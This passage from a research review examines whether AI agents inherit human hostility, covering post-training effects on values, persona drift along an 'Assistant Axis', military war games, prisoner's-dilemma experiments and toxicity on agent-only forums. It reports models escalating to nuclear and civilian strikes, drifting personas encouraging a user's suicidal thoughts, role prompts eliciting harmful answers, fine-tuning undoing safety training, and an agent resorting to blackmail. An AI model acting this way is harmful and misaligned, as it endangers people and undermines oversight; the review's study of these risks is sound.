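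| Similar games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The ranking reverses when the players have no history with each other. It even reverses within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model did better in 61 of 93 pairs, but from the second round on it did better in only 4 of 86.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to how closely people's choices match game theory's standard solutions. In games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a solution in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to that solution than base models' were. After being cheated or offered too little, people respond to how the other player has treated them, and post-trained models predict those responses less well than base models do.

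Base models still won about five comparisons to one when both models received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Assigning a suitable character didn't help the post-trained models either. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 100 of 106 comparisons when the prompt described a selfish player and 102 of 106 when it described an emotional one.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge survives post-training and only its expression changes, because a model that had simply forgotten things would not win at one-shot games and lotteries. That result rules out general damage, but a model could lose some of its understanding of revenge while still understanding lotteries. If post-training had only hidden the knowledge of revenge, one might expect a prompt about an emotional player to bring out more of it.

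The study tests prediction, and a model that predicts retaliation badly might still retaliate when it plays. The study also doesn't separate revenge from other uses of the game's history, such as keeping track of offers. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a post-trained assistant handles a dispute just as the people in its training data would.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

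Another way to find out whether a tendency comes from pretraining or fine-tuning is to swap the fine-tuning data of two base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, one of conversations and one of more than a thousand language tasks, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group. They scored each bias by comparing the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing something that tends to mislead people.

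Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the models in a group resemble one another more than they resemble models outside it. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups were far from distinct.

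The base models had shown little bias. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort judgements about logical arguments, T5's score moved from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's moved from 0.04 to −0.32. When the fine-tuning data was swapped, most models still moved in the same direction as their base model had with its original data. Fine-tuning apparently brought out a latent tendency that tests of the base models alone would have missed. If hostility worked this way, a base model that showed little of it could still become a hostile assistant after fine-tuning.

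These results don't show that the corpus was responsible, because T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture. Itzhak and colleagues showed that ordinary instruction data leaves much of a model's character in place, but neither dataset specifically targeted these biases, so they did not test what data aimed at them could do.

### Political and social values from stage to stage

A little fine-tuning can greatly change how a model answers political questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models throughout post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly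 changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

Preference training afterwards usually made little difference to the model's values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so choosing between them teaches the model little about values. The three-to-one moderator's bias survives for the same reason, because the raters are judging something else. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did differ in values, preference training could change the model's stance.

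Preference training had a larger effect on OLMo 3. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranks that model's values after each training stage, using about 44,000 queries that each set two values against each other. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell during preference training, and changed little in the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. The finished model gave safety little priority. Helpfulness and caution can evidently conflict, and the last stage that addresses them may partly undo an earlier one.

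*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) similarly reports that post-training for helpfulness weakened the compassion towards animals that a model had learned in midtraining, whereas post-training on code preserved it. Post-training can therefore weaken kind attitudes as well as hostile ones.

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political opinions pointed in the same direction at every stage of training. Those opinions could have survived from pretraining, or post-training could have taught them again, because the post-training data also leaned left. Only about 2.5% of its documents were politically engaged, less than half the share in pretraining corpora, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to 1 in the supervised data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Both ratios are more lopsided than those of any pretraining corpus in the study.

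Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training a preference into a model and then trying to remove it. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on answers to 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, using mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference from every copy. Preference training on a balanced mixture changed the copies' preferences little, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning did not restore balance with any mixture.

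A model's earlier preferences may also affect how easily its answers change, even when its current answers no longer reveal them. Liu and colleagues tried to change models' answers without retraining them. Under one intervention, models that had favoured Republican answers from the start changed 2% of their answers, while models that had started neutral and come to favour them later changed 10%. These preferences were survey opinions instilled by fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't establish how durable contempt learned in pretraining would be. It does show that knowing a model has been post-trained isn't enough to predict what will last.

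The answer also depends on how researchers measure bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that instruction-trained models often express less explicit social bias than base models, while implicit bias may persist. The chat models in Hu and colleagues' study, which generally scored lower on hostility to "them", may therefore have changed only in their explicit bias. Post-training can also add biases. In hiring tests that the same paper describes, instruction-trained models favoured women and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in base models.

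Some apparent changes may not be real. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested whether the last text used in pretraining affects a model's later behaviour. That text changed how the model learned to refuse, but two exploratory tests found no stable change in wider values. On the test for sycophancy, the models' ranking reversed when the researchers scored the answers differently.

### Do models spring back?

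If post-training adds only a thin layer to what a model learned in pretraining, it should be easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a model to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the weaker spring more, and the weaker spring represents the smaller dataset. They derive that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus were 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

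The derivation relies on strong assumptions, including that the model compresses all the datasets together. In practice, post-training comes last, and the experiments with late documents about badly behaved AIs suggested that the order of training can matter a lot.

In experiments, Ji and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

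Ji and colleagues interpret this as a rebound towards pretraining. But the second round of training pushed the models towards unsafe replies, so they would have become less safe even without any pull from the corpus. Ji and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. That is better evidence for a rebound, because nothing in that data rewarded harm. Either way, this reversion requires further training, so it is a concern for a company that customises a downloadable model but can't happen to an agent whose weights stay fixed.

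### Where the Assistant stands among other characters

A model with fixed weights can still change character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters available to three open models by having each one answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They averaged the model's internal activity in each role, much as researchers do to find a persona vector, and compared it with the model's activity when it answered as itself:

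Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other roles

The Assistant is near one end of the main dimension along which the roles vary, close to consultants, reviewers and analysts. Bards, ghosts and hermits are at the other end. For Qwen 3 32B, "moderator" was among the five roles most similar to the Assistant. "Zealot" was among the five least similar for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the least similar traits included "petty" and "sarcastic".

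This arrangement largely predates post-training. The main dimensions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in its post-trained version. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. So the Assistant seems to draw more on the helpful professionals in the training data than on the quarrelling partisans.

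Post-training doesn't tie models very securely to the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them within that range, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them out of it.

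In these conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Drift therefore didn't simply build up over time, and a practical question might bring a model back quickly.

Moving away from the Assistant made harmful replies more likely but not inevitable. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. When prompts assigned the models a character likely to comply with harmful requests, they gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% without such a prompt. When the researchers kept two of the models from moving too far from the Assistant, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

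Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. When pushed far enough from it, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical, but the study did not find that models return to human quarrelling. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, which is dangerous but isn't hostility towards an opponent. None of the four conversation topics was an argument between rival groups.

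### Settled or covered over?

Some people think post-training settles how a deployed model behaves, while others think it masks tendencies that return under pressure. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes the second view, warning that values added after pretraining can be "a thin overlay".

The first view better explains why fine-tuning changed political stances so quickly, and why a second round erased a planted party preference. It also fits the finding that giving post-trained models selfish and emotional characters did not restore their ability to predict human play. Drift can even make models more polite. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that models in long conversations tend to lose their assigned roles and revert to their default responses. This may pull them away from characters who defy social expectations, so that an assistant playing a furious partisan gradually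 becomes reasonable.

The second view better explains why biases followed the base model when the fine-tuning data changed, and why a short prompt can bring out a harmful character. It also fits Anthropic's finding that safety training made up almost entirely of ordinary chats did little to improve the behavior of an agent with access to a company's email. Tice and colleagues' results partly support both views, because post-training narrowed the gaps between models pretrained on different text about AI but didn't close them.

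Evidence that a model's internal concepts survive post-training is weaker support for the second view than it may seem, because a model can keep the concept of cruelty without being disposed to be cruel. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models learn to distinguish several kinds of moral concern during pretraining, and that post-training reorganizes those distinctions but does not create them. Marks and colleagues similarly note that internal features usually keep their meaning after post-training.

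The two views are compatible if post-training mostly governs situations that resemble its examples. Its reward would then outweigh any hostility the base model would predict in ordinary conversation, but might not in an unfamiliar or very lopsided context. This argument is weaker when applied to the role-model claim, because the documented failures include blackmail, compliance with harmful requests and strange mysticism, but little contempt for rival groups. One hint that arguments matter comes from a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues, cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in which instructions encouraging debate made the personas of interacting agents less stable.

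Long agent sessions are an important test because they can run far beyond 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) placed 23 frontier models at the end of long transcripts of coding work. Some drifted substantially from their usual character, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves, whereas Lu and colleagues' models had stayed in character while coding. The transcripts came from other models' sessions, so the result may differ when a model's own work fills the context. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely reversed the drift, but summarising the transcript to save space did not reliably do so. An exchange that short is unlikely to have rebuilt a character that the session had erased. More likely, the models could still adopt the Assistant character, and the transcript had made them less likely to do so.

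## Do agents escalate or cooperate when their interests clash?

The third link in the role-model claim is how agents treat others. If agents have learned contempt or vengefulness from people, they should show it when one can gain at another's expense. Researchers have tested this with simulated crises between states and small games from economics.

### Eight nations and fourteen days

The best-known war game is now mostly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. In each run, a single model played all eight. The nations had short histories modelled on real countries, and their aims sometimes conflicted. Every day, each agent chose from a list of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear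 attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences for the next day's prompt. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that their actions would have real-world consequences.

The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up each nation's score for the day. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral opening with no incident at all. All five models escalated early on, even from the neutral start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. These are the results for the neutral start:

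| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five models not trained on human feedback. It once justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Post-training probably restrained the other models, at least in their use of nuclear weapons.

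The comparison is rough, though. GPT-3.5 had been through such training and still matched the base model's average score, partly because it took about twice as many actions. The base model may also have been choosing carelessly. Random choice from a list of 27 actions would select any given one 3.7% of the time, so if two of them were nuclear, it would produce a nuclear rate of about 7%.

Rivera and colleagues observe that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models. They conjecture that the models may have picked up a bias towards escalation from scholarship on international relations, most of which seems to analyse how nations escalate, with much less on how they step back. They did not test this idea and say that future experiments need to.

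This claim differs from Gawdat's and Harari's because scholars who write about escalation aren't setting an example of it. A model could learn from their books that crises tend to get worse, and so predict further escalation, without becoming hostile. Rivera and colleagues also cite a finding that suggests such books aren't needed for escalation. Emery (2021) found that computer models in older war games, which involved no language models, escalated more than people did. Emery suggested that this was because such programs leave out the non-material costs of war.

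### Small changes to the prompt

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to test how easily a user could reduce its escalation. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next words. Cutting it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. A good part of the escalation therefore came from less probable word choices, but the rest remained even when the model nearly always chose the most probable words.

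Wording mattered at least as much. In the original game, agents wrote down private thoughts before acting. When Elbaum and Panter asked them to write about de-escalation strategies in particular, the score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Agents would be expected to de-escalate more after being asked to think about it, and the study didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. Still, one sentence more than halved the score, so the tendency to escalate is not very hard to change.

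Another of their prompts is somewhat relevant to the conjecture about scholarship. It included a 50-word summary of a research review on escalation, written for military planners, and lowered the score by 8%. A short piece of advice in a prompt is a weak test of what many books in the training data would do, but there was no sign that text about escalation made this model escalate.

### Whom the agents were willing to harm

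An escalation score doesn't distinguish a strike on an airbase from a strike on a hospital. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to separate the two. In each run, a single model played all six nations in an air conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each completed 30 runs. The models could strike military targets, "dual-use" sites such as railway stations, and purely civilian sites such as refugee camps, which the laws of war forbid attacking.

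Gemini's agents struck at least one civilian target in a sixth of its runs, GPT-4o's in about a third, and Llama's in two thirds. Such strikes were a small share of all decisions. Six nations taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns make up to 252 choices per run, and Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes. More worryingly, the average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks.

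Drinkall also set the same conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, changing only the regional framing. The rate of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions, although corpora contain very different writing about them and an agent that copied accounts of particular wars might fight differently in each. Two of the models did hit dual-use targets more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, so the framing had some effect, but the choice of model affected the rate of civilian strikes much more than the region did.

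### Nuclear crises with newer models

The most elaborate of these simulations is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 21 games, they chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

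Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Claude escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The games don't show which explanation is right, and no people played them for comparison.

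GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was so restrained that it lost all four. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, and the highest level it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate.

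Some of the aggression was already in the prompts. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne calls Gemini a "madman" partly because it wrote about exploiting a reputation for unpredictability, but Claude wrote much the same when it played that leader.

These transcripts also give the clearest sign that agents draw on scholarship about conflict when they reason. The models discussed credibility, escalation ladders and the advantages of seeming irrational, ideas that the strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling developed during the Cold War. The prompts used some of this vocabulary but did not explain the theory. Knowing the theory did not determine how a model acted, though. In one game, Claude recognised that each side might be misreading the other's defensive preparations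 as an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the same kind of spiral and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign.

### The prisoner's dilemma

War games have so many moving parts that it is hard to say why an agent attacked. The prisoner's dilemma reduces a conflict of interest to two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs:

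| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2, they get 2 | You get 0, they get 3 |
| **You defect** | You get 3, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more point by defecting. The other player is in the same position, so even players who don't dislike each other get 1 point each if they both reason this way, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

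Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in this game and three similar ones. When the models played only once, the five more recent ones defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then had GPT-5.2, one of the six models, check the written reasoning for 15 possible motives. Self-interest was the most common, and competitiveness almost never appeared. The defection looks much more like a correct calculation of how to maximise points, as instructed, than like ill will.

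Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave a repeated version of the dilemma a military setting. In each period, two agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome was to attack a passive opponent and the worst was to be the passive one, with mutual peace ranking above mutual attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules:

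| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange public messages | 43% |

A known ending matters because neither side has a reason to hold back in the tenth and final period. If both sides expect an attack then, restraint in the ninth period gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this argument. The most telling case is Sonnet, which never went to war under the basic rules but did so in all 20 games with a known ending, although its training was the same in both.

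Under the basic rules, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. Revenge cannot explain those attacks, because the opponent had not yet acted. GPT-5's stated reason was that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome.

Rules can also make cooperation the better choice. Tewolde and colleagues tried several additions to their games, including contracts, in which players agree in advance to transfer points depending on what each one does. If a contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give that player 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no additions, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate their move to a mediator,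 and 0.80 with contracts. Showing players the record of a stranger's earlier games helped much less, with scores of 0.23 to 0.32.

The researchers then simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever model scores best. Such competition can select for aggression, but here the outcome depended on the rules. The average fell to 0.02 under the original rules but rose to 0.99 or more with repetition, mediation or contracts.

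### When agents remember more

If agents hold grudges as people do, a longer memory should make them worse partners. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. They tested seven models in four games. They told the models to aim for the highest long-term total and that another round was very likely.

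In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see one past round, and still did when they could see 80. GPT-OSS-20B was the main exception. It cooperated 92% of the time with two visible rounds but 21% with 80, and most of the drop came between three and five rounds. All the models had more trouble cooperating in the other games. Across all four games, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game when models could see more past rounds.

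The researchers ran several further tests to find out why. In one, using a game about trust, they kept 80 rounds of history visible to the models but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the cause was the record's content rather than its length. They also counted words in the models' reasoning. As memory grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent, which looks more like fading hope of cooperation than a growing desire for revenge.

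Reasoning before deciding often reduced cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 7% of the time when it had to reason first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. The kind of reasoning also matters. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game, and with 80 visible rounds its cooperation rose to at least 96% in all four games. However, 98% of those examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

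#### Post-training can make it worse

In *COOPSHIFT*, a follow-up with the same lead author, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked which stage of training is responsible. They took seven families of open models and compared three versions of each: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, seeing either two or 40 past rounds.

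Averaged over the six games with two options per player, the longer view lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the extra decline appeared before any preference or reward training, and the last 3 points could be due to chance. With 40 rounds in view, both post-trained versions cooperated less than the base models in each of the six games.

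This appears to contradict the war game in which the base model was the most dangerous, but both results could occur if base models choose almost at random. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models in *COOPSHIFT* cooperated 53 or 54% of the time at every payoff setting, as one might expect if the payoffs had little effect on their choices. A model choosing almost at random would often cooperate when half its options are cooperative, and would sometimes use nuclear weapons when they are among its options. Randomness can't fully explain the results, since some base models did respond to the history and most cooperated well above half the time in other games. But the possibility is a reason not to conclude from this evidence that base models are either more cooperative or more aggressive than assistants.

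One test by Liu, Du and colleagues does point to something like a grudge. In a public goods game, each player keeps a unit or puts it into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. The researchers told post-trained models that the current round was the last, and either showed or hid the record of earlier rounds. In a last round, a player always ends up with more by keeping the unit, whatever happened before. Showing the record still lowered contributions by 16 points on average after supervised fine-tuning and by 12 after the final training stage. Strategy cannot explain that drop. Retaliation could, but so could simply continuing the pattern in the record. The effect also varied widely between model families, and hiding the record shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected contributions.

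### Telling the causes apart

An agent might play aggressively because of the text it learned from, its later training, the wording of the prompt, the incentives in the game, or what the other players have done. Any of these could explain a single aggressive game. The table shows what an experimenter would have to vary to test each explanation.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Closest experiment |
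|---|---|---|
| Training text | The pretraining corpus | None of these studies |
| Post-training | The stage of training, within one family of models | Liu, Du and colleagues |
| The prompt's framing | The wording, with the same rules | Elbaum and Panter; Drinkall |
| Incentives | Payoffs, number of players, known ending | Chupilkin; Tewolde and colleagues |
| The other players' conduct | The record of past rounds | Liu, Li and colleagues |

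None of these studies varied the pretraining corpus, so none can show that human conflict in the training data made an agent hostile. They do show that other factors can strongly affect an agent's behavior. Sonnet went from never going to war to always going to war once the ending was known, and contracts led agents that habitually defected to cooperate. To attribute an agent's aggression to the corpus, researchers would first have to show that it persists under changes like these.

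Reward training remains largely untested here as well. The final stage in *COOPSHIFT* used different methods for different model families, all meant to produce replies that people or scoring systems preferred. No one in these studies trained agents to beat a rival and then checked whether they had become spiteful.

Comparing models from different companies is the weakest design, though its results are often the most quoted. Gemini and Llama differ in their corpora, post-training and size, so we cannot attribute a gap in civilian strikes to any one of these differences. Comparing training stages within one model family is better because the pretraining is shared, but it shows only what later training changed.

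Incentives and training text are also harder to separate than the table suggests. When Gemini reasons backwards from the tenth period, it is responding to the rules, but it probably learned that argument from texts on game theory. Base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than post-trained models do, which makes it less likely that post-trained agents defect because they are imitating ordinary players.

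Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is because the game is simple or because it is so common in the training data. They didn't test this. One way to do so would be to keep the payoffs but change the story and the names of the options, then see whether cooperation changes.

To test the conjecture about international relations, an experimenter could continue pretraining two copies of a base model, one on histories of crises that ended in war and the other on an equal amount of text about crises that diplomats defused. A third copy would be trained further on unrelated text, to show whether the war histories made agents more aggressive or the diplomatic ones made them calmer. All three would then receive the same post-training and play the same war game. The experimenter could also place them in a dispute far from foreign policy,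 such as the cycle-lane thread. If the effect appeared only between nations, the agents would have learned how international crises usually go. If they also became harsher moderators, the text would have changed how they treat others more generally.

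## Do agents on social platforms reproduce human hostility?

Social platforms are a better place than war games or prisoner's dilemmas to look for hostility that an experimenter hasn't set up, because they don't present agents with a conflict and a short list of moves. Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit and officially open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete had spread across social media. If agents take after the people in their training data, one might expect the resemblance to show here, because that data includes so many forum threads.

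Moltbook agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools on the owner's computer. At regular intervals, OpenClaw prompts the agent to work through a checklist. A Moltbook agent downloads the site's latest instructions, reads the feed and may post or comment. Its personality is described in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit.

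### Counting insults on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, labelled about 2.5 million of them, and classed 27.6% of those as toxic, manipulative or malicious. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a report on the site's security risks, put 18.3% of 228,684 posts from the first 17 days in similar categories.

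| Label | Examples | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments | 10a Labs, posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, flattery, demands for obedience | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% | 1.5% |

Most of the harmful material was therefore not insults. The two counts are nearly the same for toxic items, the category closest to ordinary human hostility, but differ almost fivefold for malicious ones. Both counts also include anti-human rhetoric under "manipulative", so the toxic row omits some hostility towards people as a group.

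Agents were most toxic when writing about politics, much as humans seem to be, with 35.6% of political items labelled toxic. But only 0.3% of all items were political, and these made up just a few per cent of the toxic items. Agents wrote far more about their own identity, technology and abstract questions.

The political figure also looks doubtful, because only 0.22% of political items, about 17 out of 7,642, counted as safe, and more than that were probably neutral. Human experts labelled 44,376 posts, and software gave every other item the label of the expert-labelled posts closest to it in meaning. A calm post about a massacre could be close in meaning to furious posts about the same massacre, so the software may have labelled some posts by their subject rather than their tone.

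Ten of the 30,528 posting accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items, and the most prolific of them posted near-copies of the same text. The overall rate is therefore less informative about a typical agent than it seems.

Moltbook's agents also hardly ever argued. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label how each comment related to the post above it. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and a conflict in only 0.01%. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. The human figures come from studies with different definitions of reciprocity (the lowest is for mutual follows on Twitter), but the gap is wide. A feud requires participants to keep answering each other, and 91.4% of Moltbook's authors never returned to their own threads.

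Only 29.8% of the toxic comments appeared under posts that were also labelled toxic, so most weren't retaliation against a toxic post either. Insulting everyone in a civil conversation is certainly hostile, but a quarrel like the one about the cycle lane doesn't develop this way.

### Does one hostile post lead to another?

On human networks, negative posts attract attention and can provoke more negativity. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments, which a classifier had labelled negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. But 53% of agents' replies to negative content were neutral, 30% were negative and 17% were positive.

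Negativity spread a little. Agents' replies to negative content were negative 30% of the time, compared with 17% for neutral content. Very active agents contributed to this. When the researchers left out the most active 10%, the rate for negative content fell to 23%.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues attribute the neutral replies to post-training. That is plausible, but they didn't run their classifier on a human forum, so their comparison with people relies on older studies that used other methods. Negative sentiment is also only a rough measure of hostility, as it was in the tests with "We are" and "They are".

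Chirper.ai, an older platform of the same kind, launched in 2023. Its users write a short description of an agent, which then posts and comments by itself. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, January 2026) audited about 75,000 of these agents by reconstructing their histories. It counted a text as toxic if its score from an automated detector was in the top 10% for the whole platform. Because this threshold is relative, the audit can compare agents and situations but can't show how toxic Chirper was overall.

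The researchers treated each post that an agent commented on as a stimulus and the comment as its response. They then calculated two rates for every agent:

influence-driven response rate = toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts the agent replied to

spontaneous response rate = toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all the agent's toxic replies

Suppose an agent replies to 20 toxic posts, and 8 of those replies are toxic. It also writes 2 toxic replies to civil posts, for a total of 10 toxic replies. Its influence-driven rate is 8/20, or 0.4, and its spontaneous rate is 2/10, or 0.2.

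Across agents, the influence-driven and spontaneous rates had a correlation of −0.81. Coppolillo and colleagues see a trade-off between agents that react to toxic posts and agents that need no provocation. But the correlation is partly a result of how the rates are calculated. If the agent in the example were toxic in 18 of its 20 replies to toxic posts, its influence-driven rate would rise to 0.9 and its spontaneous rate would fall to 0.1, even though it treated the civil posters as before.

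The audit also found that agents that had replied to more toxic posts were more likely to have written toxic comments. The number of toxic posts an agent had replied to was enough to predict, with about 87% accuracy, whether its toxic comments had passed a set threshold. These figures don't show that exposure to toxicity made agents toxic. An agent inclined to insult people may choose to reply to more toxic posts. An agent that comments more also has more opportunities to be toxic, and replying to more non-toxic posts was also linked to a higher probability of toxic comments, though the increase was smaller. The researchers could not see which posts an agent had read without replying.

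### Who was writing?

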